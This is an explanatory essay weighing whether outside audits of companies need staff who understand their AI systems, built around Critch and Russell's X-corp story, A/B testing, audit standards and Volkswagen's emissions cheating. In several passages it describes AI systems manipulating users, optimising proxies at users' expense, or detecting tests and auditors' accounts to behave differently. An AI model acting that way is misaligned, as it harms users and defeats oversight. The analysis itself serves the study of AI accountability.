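# Staff understanding of AI decisions and the external accountability of companies

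## Audits, accountability and interpretable systems

Many companies now leave business decisions to software that has learned from data. It ranks the posts in a social media feed, screens job applicants and picks which version of a web page a shop keeps. When people outside the company want to know whether those decisions do harm, the usual proposal is an audit. But the company's own employees may not know why the software does what it does. The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) hold in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, that an audit cannot succeed in that case. Others think an auditor can succeed even if the staff don't understand the software.

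### What accountability is, and what an audit adds to it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense comes from the study of public administration and is narrower than common usage, in which "accountability" can mean anything from openness to good behaviour. For a company, the forum might be a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee.

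Under Bovens's definition, a company that publishes a long description of its algorithms has been transparent, but if no particular body can question the description, nobody has held the company to account. Bovens also requires that the company could face consequences, because otherwise it is only volunteering information. These consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition to AI systems themselves and finds that people too often cannot question them, let alone sanction them. Since a court can effectively fine a company but not its ranking model, the company has to answer for the model's decisions, and its managers and engineers have to explain them.

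An audit is a systematic examination against stated criteria. It gives the forum something to judge, but the forum still has to make the judgment. Bovens notes that public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce anything, so a parliament has to put pressure on the minister. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) similarly describes the information from an AI audit as only raw material that some forum has to understand and use.

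New York City's Local Law 144, for example, separates auditing from enforcement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that an independent auditor must test an automated hiring tool for bias before its first use and every year after that, and that the public must get a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, not the auditor, enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per instance. If the department never opened a case, the audits would continue, but nobody in particular would hold employers accountable.

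AI audits often lead to no concrete change. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some of this work led to consequences such as a recall, a redesign or a new rule. When an audit changes nothing, the cause may therefore be a weak forum rather than opaque software or staff who don't understand it.

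### Who does the auditing, and what they can see

In an internal audit, company employees examine the work of a team they do not belong to. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, consider direct access to systems the internal auditor's chief advantage, since outsiders typically cannot get at training data or intermediate versions of a model. According to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), internal auditors can at least request whatever they need. But they work for the company whose weaknesses they are supposed to find. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that companies rarely share the results with outsiders, and that the public does not regard such audits as independent.

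External auditors do not work for the company they audit, but the company often commissions the audit, and the contract then determines what they may see. This can range from nearly everything, as in some certification schemes, to only what a customer sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firms building the most capable AI models grant inside access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that these firms can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. The paper calls for auditors to have much more access, including to model internals, governance records and interviews with staff, though the usefulness of interviews depends on what the staff know.

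Journalists, academics, charities and regulators also investigate companies uninvited. Most work from outputs, which they collect by setting up test accounts, copying pages in bulk, or asking volunteers to donate their data. Regulators, unlike the others, can compel answers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they can demand that a very large platform explain the design and logic of its recommender system, which the platform's staff may be unable to do.

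Even when a company publishes its code, outsiders can lack information they need to understand the system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that the social network X had released for its main feed, working backwards from what the user sees. In 13 places the running code depended on a model, a service, a list or a setting that was missing from the release, and they had no engineers to ask about these gaps.

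Researchers define audit terms differently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if the auditor has any contract with the company, so a hired outside firm counts as internal. Cen and Alur call the same firm "external" and keep "third-party" for auditors whom the company did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) observes that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits do not conventionally count as audits. When comparing claims about "external audits", it therefore helps to check who hired the auditor.

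### Written rules, learned models and black boxes

X's feed uses both hand-written rules and learned models. A programmer wrote the rule that removes posts older than 48 hours, and anyone who reads it can see why a three-day-old post is missing. The models rank the remaining posts by predicting how likely the user is to engage with each one, and nobody wrote a rule that produces those predictions.

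A model of this kind is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the general shape of the formula, collect past examples (this user saw that post and replied to it) and pick a way of scoring errors. A training program then runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. At the end, the engineers know the data, the procedure and the final value of every parameter, and they can repeat the arithmetic behind any output. But the parameters don't come with explanations, and repeating the arithmetic only produces the same output again. The engineers can therefore know exactly how they trained the model and still not know what about the post or the user led it to rank one post above another, or why.

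Not every learned model is like this. Suppose a bank's training program arrives at:

score = 2 × (years in current job) − 3 × (missed payments)

A system is interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches a decision by looking at the system itself. For example, suppose a loan scoring system gives a 4 to an applicant with five years in the job and two missed payments. A loan officer can work out by hand that the score would have been 7 with one missed payment. Rules written by hand may still be impossible to follow, and X's published code runs to roughly 615,000 lines. Interpretability comes in degrees, and it depends on who is looking and how long they have.

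A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, because the workings are either secret or too complex. If a bank keeps its formula secret, the formula is a black box to applicants but not to the bank's staff. If the bank uses a large neural network (a learned model that passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic), the system may be a black box even to the engineers who built it. Handing over the files would end the secrecy but would not make a complex system easier to understand.

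Writers on auditing use "black box" both for systems that outsiders cannot look inside and for systems too complex for people to understand, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Cen and Alur use "black-box access" to mean that an auditor may submit inputs and observe outputs without looking inside, whether or not anyone at the company could explain how the system works. Critch and Russell use "black box" to mean a system whose workings a human could not decipher in any reasonable amount of time.

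An explanation is an account of a decision given to someone, and it may not match how the system reached the decision. Say the bank rejects an applicant using a neural network, then fits a simple formula that imitates the network to give her a reason. If the formula agrees with the network in nine cases out of ten, then in the tenth it describes a decision that the network did not make. Even in the other nine, it could be reaching the same answer in a different way, for example by using income where the network uses postcode. Staff who read such an explanation learn something, but they do not learn how the network reached its decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Critch and Russell quote, warned in 2019 that explaining black boxes, instead of building readable models in the first place, was likely to perpetuate bad practice.

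It is not obvious how much of this an audit requires. Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed, whether or not it is explainable, but they still list explainability among the things that help.

### How automated A/B testing works

Critch and Russell build their argument around a company that runs automated A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on customers. For example, a subscription site that wants more sign-ups might test its existing page, version A, against a version B with a countdown clock. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes how software assigns each visitor to a version at random, often half and half, and shows them the same version on every visit. Since only chance determines who sees which page, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else.

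The software then records what people do, works out the chosen measure for each group and subtracts:

effect of B = average under B − average under A

If 5.0% of visitors sign up under A and 5.4% under B, the effect is 0.4 percentage points. A gap that size is very unlikely to be luck with 100,000 visitors in each group but easily could be with 1,000, so the software runs a statistical test before anyone declares a winner.

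Sign-ups here are a proxy measure, a number that a company sets a system to raise in place of the benefit it really wants. Companies use proxies because they need something they can measure within a couple of weeks. The best-known case of a proxy going badly wrong comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that a bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results. The broken version looked better on both queries per user, which rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user, which rose by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Analysts took weeks to months to explain this and four other puzzling results each.

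In ordinary A/B testing, a person looks at the result and makes the decision. When the process is automated, software makes the best-scoring variant the new baseline and keeps testing further changes against it. Nobody has to give a reason at any point, because the comparison needs only two averages. Kohavi (2016) illustrates this with the naval doctor James Lind, who gave oranges and lemons to two sailors with scurvy and saw them recover. Lind did not know why the fruit worked, and he went on to try lemon juice that he had concentrated by heating, which destroyed the vitamin C.

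There is a decent case for adopting changes before anyone can explain why they work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, so people's theories about what would work were mostly wrong. But automatic selection also picks variants that did well by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 useless variants will look different from the baseline by chance, and about 25 of those will look better. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a version of this problem in a system that automates much of the research on a recommender. Lucky results became the new baseline, and the apparent progress could not always be reproduced. The system leaves live A/B tests and full release to humans.

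Other companies have closed more of the loop. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou in which a language model draws on past experiments, writes a new strategy, reads the live results and sets up the next round. It scores each variant roughly like this:

score = weighted gains on core measures − λ × weighted falls in guardrail measures

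Guardrails are metrics that the company does not want to see drop, and λ sets how heavily a drop counts. In live use, the system raised the value of goods sold by 4.829% and improved every guardrail. It also records a motivation and a mechanism for each strategy, which staff can read. The test confirms that a variant won, but not that the stated mechanism is the reason, and the score leaves out any harm that no guardrail measures. If a company automatically raises a proxy without an adequate test for such harm, its optimisation is unchecked.

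Suppose a regulator asks a company whether years of automated tests have harmed its users, and no employee can explain why the winning variants won. People disagree about whether outsiders can still hold the company accountable by measuring its system's effects on people, or whether a successful audit needs someone inside the company who understands the system.

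## The case that an audit depends on staff understanding

Critch and Russell sort the harms that AI could do to society by who caused them and what those people expected. They make their argument in a short passage on "willful indifference", the category for companies that have reason to expect harm but let it happen as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Such a company would find it hard to reform itself. Even if employees spot a danger, managers have little reason to change a very profitable strategy unless they think outsiders might expose the company or step in. An audit could make managers worry about this, provided the auditors are able to find something.

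### The story of X-corp

X-corp is a fictional tech company with an automated A/B testing system that tries new parameter values to attract more users. The system finds settings that lead users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can fix. As more people join, it gets harder to stay out, and the company makes a great deal of money. Critch and Russell use the word "racketeering" for a system that learns to create new problems for its users so that they rely on it more.

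Some employees complain that X-corp can't adequately check whether its testing benefits users, though they don't claim to know that the testing does harm. Management never finds it convenient to make major changes to a profitable strategy.

One employee then manages to bring in an outside non-profit to assess the ethics of X-corp's use of AI. The auditors find the testing system opaque, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible to them. Opponents of the audit add that nobody has the technology to make such a complex system intelligible to a human anyway. Without conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, the auditors find no fault, and X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

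Critch and Russell made the story up, so it can't show how often this happens. It is useful because it rules out most of the usual explanations for a failed audit. Employees speak up, the auditors don't work for X-corp, and somebody lets them in. The remaining explanations are the opaque system and the lack of any law about it. But Critch and Russell never mention whether the auditors talked to X-corp's users, who suffer the harm. The auditors were looking for "ethical infractions within the company", which depend partly on what X-corp's people did and knew.

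### The argument in steps

The reasoning that follows the story takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. An audit of a company's activities can succeed only if the company's staff understand those activities.
2. When AI carries out an activity, staff understand the activity only if they can interpret what the AI does.
3. Auditors are outsiders, so the company must also be able to explain to them what the AI does.
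4. Some common ways of training AI produce systems that no human can decipher in a reasonable amount of time.
5. Therefore, if a company uses such a system to carry out its activities, an audit of those activities cannot succeed.

Critch and Russell therefore want researchers to find alternatives or refinements to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that people can understand and that perform about as well. They cite work suggesting that the loss of performance may be very small, and they add that researchers need to consider how much information a person can take in.

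According to the argument, staff understanding is necessary for a successful audit, but it need not be sufficient. Staff could understand a system perfectly, and the audit could still fail because the auditor is lazy or the regulator never reads the report. Critch and Russell don't say what counts as success. An audit might only have to establish that users are worse off, or it might also have to establish why, and who at the company is to blame. The argument is much more plausible under the second, more demanding standard.

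The case opens with the premise that auditors need staff who understand AI decisions. It includes no argument for this premise, which seems to rest on three unstated assumptions.

One assumption behind this case is that auditors learn about a company through its staff. If an auditor could get everything from logs, test accounts and the model itself, ignorant staff would be only a nuisance. The assumption is fairly reasonable for a large company, where an outsider who is there for a few weeks doesn't know which of several thousand database tables matter or what their columns mean. Bekavac and Mayer had X's published code and still had gaps that only an engineer could have filled.

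The argument also assumes that understanding an activity means knowing its reasons as well as its effects. X-corp's staff can look up the effects, including which settings performed best, by how much, and how they changed revenue. If knowing these counts as understanding the activity, then staff can understand it while the system remains a black box, and the argument's second step fails. James Lind understood citrus fruit in this weaker sense, because he had seen it cure scurvy. But he didn't know why it worked, and he ruined the cure when he changed the recipe.

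The argument also depends on staff being candid, because an auditor learns nothing from an engineer who understands the system but keeps quiet. At X-corp the worried employees are candid, but the managers have every incentive not to be. When staff are not candid, greater understanding could even make an audit less reliable, since the people who know a system best are also best placed to mislead an auditor about it. Interpretability offers some protection, because an auditor who can follow the system can check the engineer's claims against it.

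### A worked example

The following company and its numbers are fictional. A free file-sharing service wants more sign-ups. When a user sends a file to someone without an account, that person gets a link. Under version A, every link works for ten days and the recipient gets one reminder. Under version B, a neural network decides how long each recipient's link lasts, from one day to ten, and how many reminders to send. The testing software assigns 100,000 users to each version for four weeks and counts the users who bring in at least one new sign-up:

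version A: 8,000 of 100,000 users, or 8.0%

version B: 9,200 of 100,000 users, or 9.2%

With this many users, a gap of 1.2 percentage points is far too big to be due to chance, so the software makes B the new baseline. The users who send files keep using the service as much as before, and the company's guardrail measures hold steady. But the test doesn't track the recipients, who are the people who might suffer.

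At least two explanations fit the 9.2% that the software recorded. Perhaps B's reminders reach people at a good time, and they try the service and like it. Or perhaps the network has learned to give the links that expire soonest to recipients who open a file repeatedly. These people need the file most, and they have to sign up to get it back. That would be X-corp's racket on a small scale, with users unwittingly causing trouble for their colleagues that only the company can fix.

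An auditor now arrives and starts asking questions.

| What the auditor asks | What staff can answer | Does the answer need the system's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system supposed to raise? | The share of users who bring in a sign-up | No |
| Which version won, and by how much? | B, by 1.2 percentage points | No |
| How long did links last under B? | The logs give the length of every link | No |
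| Did recipients lose files they still needed? | Nobody has checked, but the logs record clicks on dead links | No |
| Did B win because of the reminders or the short links? | Nobody knows, but staff could test each change separately | No, if staff run the extra test |
| Why did one recipient get one day and another ten? | Nobody can say | Yes |
| What would B do if a hospital started using the service? | Staff can only guess from past results | Largely |
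| Did managers know that B targeted people who needed their files? | Staff can describe emails and meetings | Partly, since managers can't know what nobody could find out |

An auditor can learn a lot without understanding why the network made its decisions. Suppose someone counts clicks on dead links and finds that 2,000 recipients clicked on one under A and 21,000 under B. The company would then have locked out 19,000 more people under B to get 1,200 more users to bring in a sign-up. Most auditors would call that a finding.

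It is harder to find out whom the network targets. Staff would see the pattern if they thought to compare the length of each link with how often the recipient had opened the file. But the network may use hundreds of facts about each recipient, and combinations of them, so staff have to guess which comparison to run. With an interpretable system, they could read off the answer. They could also see the danger to a hospital before it signed up, whereas the count of dead links is only available after people have lost their files.

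The example therefore supports only the claim that some audit findings require staff understanding, mainly those about targeting, new situations and what the company knew. Critch and Russell themselves ask for measurements that don't require it. They suggest that tech companies with many users keep accounts of how they affect those users' well-being, and that society continually examine companies that deploy interactive algorithms, as it does food and drug companies.

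### Why managers could no longer look the other way

Critch and Russell also expect interpretable systems to give morally indifferent companies fewer chances to "look the other way". They don't explain how, but the example of the file-sharing company suggests a mechanism.

With the neural network in place, an employee who worries about recipients has only a suspicion. Her manager can truthfully tell her that nobody knows why B won and that the users who send files seem happy. He can ask her to come back when she has evidence, and he doesn't have to help her gather it, since that would take staff time and might cost the company money. He benefits from this ignorance, which the system produces without any effort on his part.

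Suppose the company had instead used a short list of rules, and one of them gave a one-day link to anyone who had opened a file more than five times. The employee could copy that rule into an email. Her manager could still leave it in place, but he would be doing so knowingly, and an auditor who found the rule and the email could prove it. This matters even if the auditor could have discovered the lock-outs alone, because courts and regulators often treat a company more severely if it knew about a harm.

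This only works on managers who fear exposure, and it doesn't make them care about recipients. An indifferent manager might also avoid reading the rules, so someone would need to be assigned to read them and report what they found. X-corp's managers ignored a warning from their own staff. Interpretability would have made that warning more specific and harder to ignore, but they could still have ignored it.

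### What financial auditors ask of a company

Financial auditing is the obvious place to look for support, because auditors have had decades to work out what they need from the companies they examine. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put those needs into law for listed companies. According to the US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2023), the profession's view is that auditors share responsibility for the quality of financial reporting with company management, the board's audit committee and regulators.

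Management is responsible for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. According to SuperfastCPA's *AUD CPA Exam*, a study guide for US accountants, management must confirm in writing that it has met its responsibilities for designing, setting up and maintaining these controls. The auditor then gives a separate opinion on whether the controls were effective at the end of the year, under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies.

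Auditors also rely on access to staff. They learn how a business records its transactions by asking employees and inspecting manuals, among other methods, according to *Walk-through tests*, a guide from the audit software company Audit Assistant. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its start to its entry in the accounts and questions the people who handle it. *How to maximise the value and effectiveness of your walkthroughs*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, encourages auditors to send the company their notes on a system and ask whether the notes are correct. At the file-sharing service, an auditor who followed one link through version B would get clear answers until the link reached the network, but nobody at the company could correct the auditor's notes on what happened there.

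The standards come closest to Critch and Russell's premise in their rules on written statements from management. According to PCAOB's *AI 21* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation"), these statements ordinarily cover violations and possible violations of the law. Under PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* (2017), an auditor cannot give a clean opinion if management refuses to provide written statements. The auditor must ordinarily decline to give any opinion or withdraw from the job, though a qualified opinion is acceptable in some circumstances. The auditor must also reconsider whether to trust management's other statements.

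A financial auditor who is missing essential evidence is supposed to say so and withhold a clean opinion. By this standard, the X-corp auditors were wrong to report no fault when they couldn't get the evidence they needed. The rule concerns managers who refuse to sign, and X-corp's managers might well have signed, but the same principle could apply to managers who can't explain what they are signing for. An auditor who reported "we cannot tell whether this system harms users, because nobody at the company knows how it works" would at least have given a regulator something to act on.

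The standards give much less support to the assumption that staff will be candid. The PCAOB treats written statements as a complement to other audit work. For example, an auditor investigates the company's dealings with related parties before asking management to sign a statement about them. A manual from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada requires auditors checking whether a control is in place to do more than ask the responsible staff. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns that managers may commit or conceal fraud, and it lists doing nothing beyond asking questions among the auditor failures that inspectors have found. Financial auditors use what staff tell them to decide where to look, and then check it.

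The analogy is also weaker on interpretability than it first appears. Managers vouch for their controls, which they can do without following every calculation. The managers of the file-sharing service could truthfully sign a statement that they count dead links before every launch and reject any version that raises the number by more than a tenth. They would be answerable for that control even if they could not explain how the underlying network worked. So the financial standards show that auditors need managers who know how they control a system, which takes less understanding than knowing why the system behaves as it does.

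*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* recounts that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, financial auditors kept to their manual procedures and worked "around the computer", without looking inside it. In the 1970s, the Equity Funding scandal and a new law against foreign corruption pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems more thoroughly, which increased the need to audit the systems directly. This is a reasonable precedent for distrusting audits that examine only a system's inputs and outputs. But accounting software followed rules that programmers had written, and an auditor who looked inside could read those rules.

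### Records made before the auditor arrives

Auditors need documents as well as people. In *The Production Web*, another story in the same paper by Critch and Russell, fully automated companies trade with each other so fast that human leaders lose track of how they produce anything. Audits reveal little because the companies keep no records that a human can easily read, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. Critch and Russell compare this with US food and drug regulation, which requires grocery stores and pharmacies to keep legible records. They suggest companies might document algorithms in a standard diagram language, like the one software engineers use to map IT systems and the people who interact with them.

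An essay from the IBM Center for The Business of Government argues more directly that an organisation has to document its activities before anyone can audit them. It takes its concept of verifiability from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Information is verifiable if qualified people who independently examine the same evidence would reach essentially similar conclusions. For a learned model, the records might cover everything from how engineers cleaned the data to how the company trained employees to act on the results. Without such records, two auditors of X-corp could reach opposite conclusions and nobody could tell which was right.

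The IBM Center essay also gives a reason to examine more than a model's outputs. A developer might find that a loan model favours certain groups of applicants, perhaps because those groups dominate the training data, and adjust its parameters until it performs equally well for every group. But if nobody has looked at the data, the bias may come back when the bank starts lending to a different population. An auditor who tested the adjusted model only on the existing population would have passed it. The essay concludes that auditors need to examine inputs as well as outputs, and need cooperation from the people who built and use the model.

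*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* contains a detailed plan for producing such records. Its internal audit has five stages, and each leaves documents behind:

- In scoping, auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact.
- In mapping, they list who worked on the system and interview people close to its development.
- In artifact collection, they gather the documents that describe the data and the model, and may require the product team to write any that are missing.
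- In testing, they try to make the system fail and rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
- In reflection, auditors and engineers agree on a plan for fixing what they found.

Everything goes into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, who must by law be able to show how they developed a product. The file should let a reader reconstruct the key decisions, and a shorter report summarizes it. Outside auditors can then use these documents to learn what staff understood about the system when they built it, even if those staff have since changed jobs.

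At the file-sharing service, the scoping stage alone might have prevented the harm. Auditors would have asked who could be affected by a change to the links, and somebody would have mentioned recipients. However, the plan depends on people having time for this. It describes auditing as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and a company that tests thousands of automated changes a year can't put each one through five stages of review. It would have to audit the testing system as a whole, including the measures it uses and the harms it leaves out, and accept that nobody will review most of the winning versions.

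Nearly all of these records concern how people built a system and what they tested. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* acknowledges that a model's parameters can be hard to interpret, and it quotes the law professor Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas, who want both the model and the process behind it explained. A company could complete every document in the plan even if nobody could interpret its model. The paper is therefore good evidence that outside auditors depend on what people inside a company know and write down, but weaker evidence for Critch and Russell's further step, that the AI itself must be interpretable.

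### Making the demand harder to refuse

X-corp's defenders argued that no existing technology could make the system intelligible, which was their one argument that no auditor could answer. Critch (2020) had considered this kind of refusal three years before the X-corp story, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch rated ten fields of AI research by how much they could help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Interpretability and accountability shared the highest score, 8 out of 10.

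The main idea of Critch's essay is the governance demand, his term for social or political pressure on companies to make their technology produce or avoid some effect on society. "AI should be fair" is one example. Legislators and professional bodies rarely impose a requirement that looks technically impossible, so a company can defeat a demand by persuading people that nobody could meet it. This is easy when the necessary methods are ten years of research away and harder when they are one year away. Once the methods exist, a company that resists has to refuse something that others can show to be feasible. If one company complies, refusal becomes even harder for its competitors. Critch thinks that anticipating such demands and working on solutions early is the most important thing a computer scientist can do to prevent these catastrophes. He admits that a company can still refuse a feasible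 demand, and he warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

He expects three benefits from interpretability in particular. Developers would misjudge their own systems less often. Rival companies and countries could cooperate more easily, because they could see what each other's systems were doing. And outsiders could hold companies to account for the principles built into a system, perhaps before those principles caused serious harm. The file-sharing company's staff would have had this last advantage with the hospital.

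Critch made a similar complaint about the companies themselves in 2020. He wrote that tech companies were "black boxes" to society because they could develop almost any algorithm in private. By contrast, a pharmaceutical company that works with dangerous viruses must get authorisation, follow standard safety protocols and let third parties audit its compliance. He hoped that researchers who were uneasy about black-box products would become uneasy about black-box companies too.

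Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Critch wrote as if demands for accountability were generally legitimate. Filan argued that many are unjust or useless, and that established companies sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. A requirement to explain every automated decision could well have that effect, since a start-up can't afford the documentation department that a large company can. Filan did agree that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably be better for safety than leaving everything to boards and employees, but he thought researchers should choose which demands to make feasible. Critch replied that he valued European data protection law for getting governments started on deciding what tech companies may build, which doesn't really answer the worry about bad rules.

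Resting the case on feasibility is also risky. If researchers try for years to make large models interpretable and fail, companies will have better grounds for refusing than they had before. But a demand can sometimes remain reasonable even when the most powerful technology can't meet it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain their mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models that nobody can see inside. Lenders can't avoid that requirement by arguing that neural networks are too complicated, because they have other ways of deciding who gets a mortgage.

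## The case for accountability without staff understanding

Demanding an explanation is only one way to hold a mortgage lender accountable. A regulator could also check how the lender's decisions affect borrowers, make the lender prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, or send in experts to examine the model. None of these obviously requires the lender's staff to know why the model approves one person and rejects another. If they work well enough, Critch and Russell are wrong to say that a successful audit needs staff who understand the company's activities.

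### Judging a system by its effects

An outcome audit tests how a system treats people or test accounts without examining how it decides. Researchers used this method on human decisions long before they used it on software. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1991 study of new-car sales by Ian Ayres, in which women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men even when they negotiated in the same way. Ayres didn't need the sellers to explain their prices, and they may not have been able to, since people are often unaware of their own biases. Few people would excuse a car dealer because its employees, like an opaque AI system, couldn't explain their decisions.

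An auditor can test software in much the same way. Take a hiring tool that reads applications and passes some of them on to a recruiter. The auditor first has to pick a possible harm, say that the tool favours men. She writes 2,000 applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Then she submits them all and records what happens to each pair. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

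- both copies pass: 700 pairs
- neither copy passes: 1,150 pairs
- only the man's copy passes: 100 pairs
- only the woman's copy passes: 50 pairs

40% of the men and 37.5% of the women pass. To find out whether that gap could be luck, the auditor looks at the 150 pairs in which the copies got different results. If names made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, like 150 coin tosses, and a split as lopsided as 100 to 50 would come up less than once in 10,000 tries. Since only the name differed within a pair, the name must have changed the outcome.

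A study of online advertising found that changing a user's gender changed the advertisements the user saw, including those for high-paying jobs. Kroll and colleagues note that the researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data. But a regulator who wants to stop discrimination can act on the result without knowing the mechanism.

Cen and Alur think that AI systems are particularly well suited to this kind of testing. An auditor can give a system the same question thousands of times, which a human recruiter would not tolerate, and can do so before the company releases it. The method also works on any model, however complex, because the auditor never looks inside.

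Liability for harm rests on the same idea. Under strict liability, a person who suffers harm has to show that the company's product or activity caused it (and, for a product, usually that the product was defective), but not that anyone at the company was careless. The reasons for the model's decision are irrelevant, and ignorance is no defence. In the example of the fictional file-sharing service, version B got 1,200 more users to bring in a sign-up but locked 19,000 more recipients out of their files. If each of those users is worth $20 to the company and a court awards $5 for each lock-out, B earns the company $24,000 and costs it $95,000, so the company would drop B even if it never learned why B won.

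In practice, hardly anyone sues over $5, and the evidence of what caused the loss is in the company's own logs. Some liability rules make companies disclose such evidence to the people suing them. Other rules make a company pay only if it was negligent, and then a court has to ask what its staff could have foreseen, so their understanding still matters.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows how much outsiders can discover by measuring effects. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. When they realised they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, they decided to cheat. Their software detected official emissions tests and kept the car's emissions low only during them.

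The cars regularly passed the American tests, as Fortune (2015) reported. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group, took this as good news and set out to prove that modern diesels were clean. It also wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University emissions research centre that did the work for the ICCT.

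In the spring of 2013 the centre tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road: a BMW X5, a Volkswagen Passat and a Volkswagen Jetta. For the road tests, the engineers used portable measuring equipment. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, reported that one of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The engineers measured these emissions without knowing their cause. Arvind Thiruvengadam, who worked on the tests, told Autoblog (2015) that he had not analysed the software, though he could think of plenty of ways for a car to detect a test, such as a switch that senses when the hood is up.

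The ICCT received the final report in May 2014. Volkswagen at first denied cheating, and its engineers admitted it to California's air regulator only in September 2015. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty over a scheme involving about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty & Pay $4.3 Billion*.

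The Volkswagen case is good evidence that outsiders can find a harm without help from staff. It is weaker evidence that they can hold a company to account when staff don't understand the system, because Volkswagen's engineers understood theirs. If the engineers had instead trained a neural network to pass emissions tests, and it had learned on its own to recognise the laboratory, the road tests would have given the same readings and a regulator could still have ordered the cars off the road. But the criminal case would have been very different. The U.S. Department of Justice won convictions for conspiracy and, because the company had destroyed documents, for obstruction of justice, and both crimes depend on what people at the company knew.

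The case also undermines Cen and Alur's claim that the results of testing from the outside are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Volkswagen's official results didn't match, because the cars could detect when they were being tested. A website that recognises an auditor's test accounts could likewise treat them differently, so the auditor has to make them look like ordinary accounts.

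### Harms that nobody thinks to measure

Critch and Russell could reply that nitrogen oxides are an unusually easy case. Kimball (2015) points out in *The research team that caught Volkswagen* that governments had regulated them since the 1970s. There was a legal limit, and instruments could check a car against it. The ICCT wasn't looking for fraud, but it was measuring nitrogen oxides.

X-corp's users suffer a harm that has no legal limit and no instrument to measure it. Test accounts would be especially bad at finding it, because users create the problems for one another and a test account has no friends or colleagues. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't help much once nearly everyone has joined. An auditor would have to guess what kind of trouble X-corp was causing and then ask people about it.

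Another of Critch and Russell's stories describes this kind of harm. A company releases an assistant that suggests replies to emails and privately tells the user why each reply is a good idea. It learns from which suggestions people send. People send more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous, so it gradually teaches them to keep secrets and worry about giving offence. It takes years for everyone to notice. The creators then wish they had asked users questions such as how they felt about their email that day.

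The story supports both sides. Nobody measured the harm in time, which is Critch and Russell's complaint about relying on outcomes, but asking the missing question would have taken almost no effort and no understanding of the model. Critch and Russell's comparison with food safety also favours outcome testing. They mention that traces of lead in food slowly damage people's mental health, though no one could notice the lead in a single meal. Regulators deal with this by testing food, which doesn't require grocers to know what lead does to the brain.

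But someone had to discover that lead was harmful before anyone could test for it. An interpretable system has an advantage here, because a person reading it may come across a harm that she wasn't looking for. An engineer who saw that the email assistant gave higher scores to replies that made people anxious could recognise the problem without having suspected it beforehand.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

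Some complaints about automated decisions concern how an individual case was handled rather than average effects. A rejected borrower may suspect that the bank changed its rule after seeing her name, or that it made an exception for somebody else. Kroll and colleagues want decision-makers to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed their rules in advance and applied them consistently.

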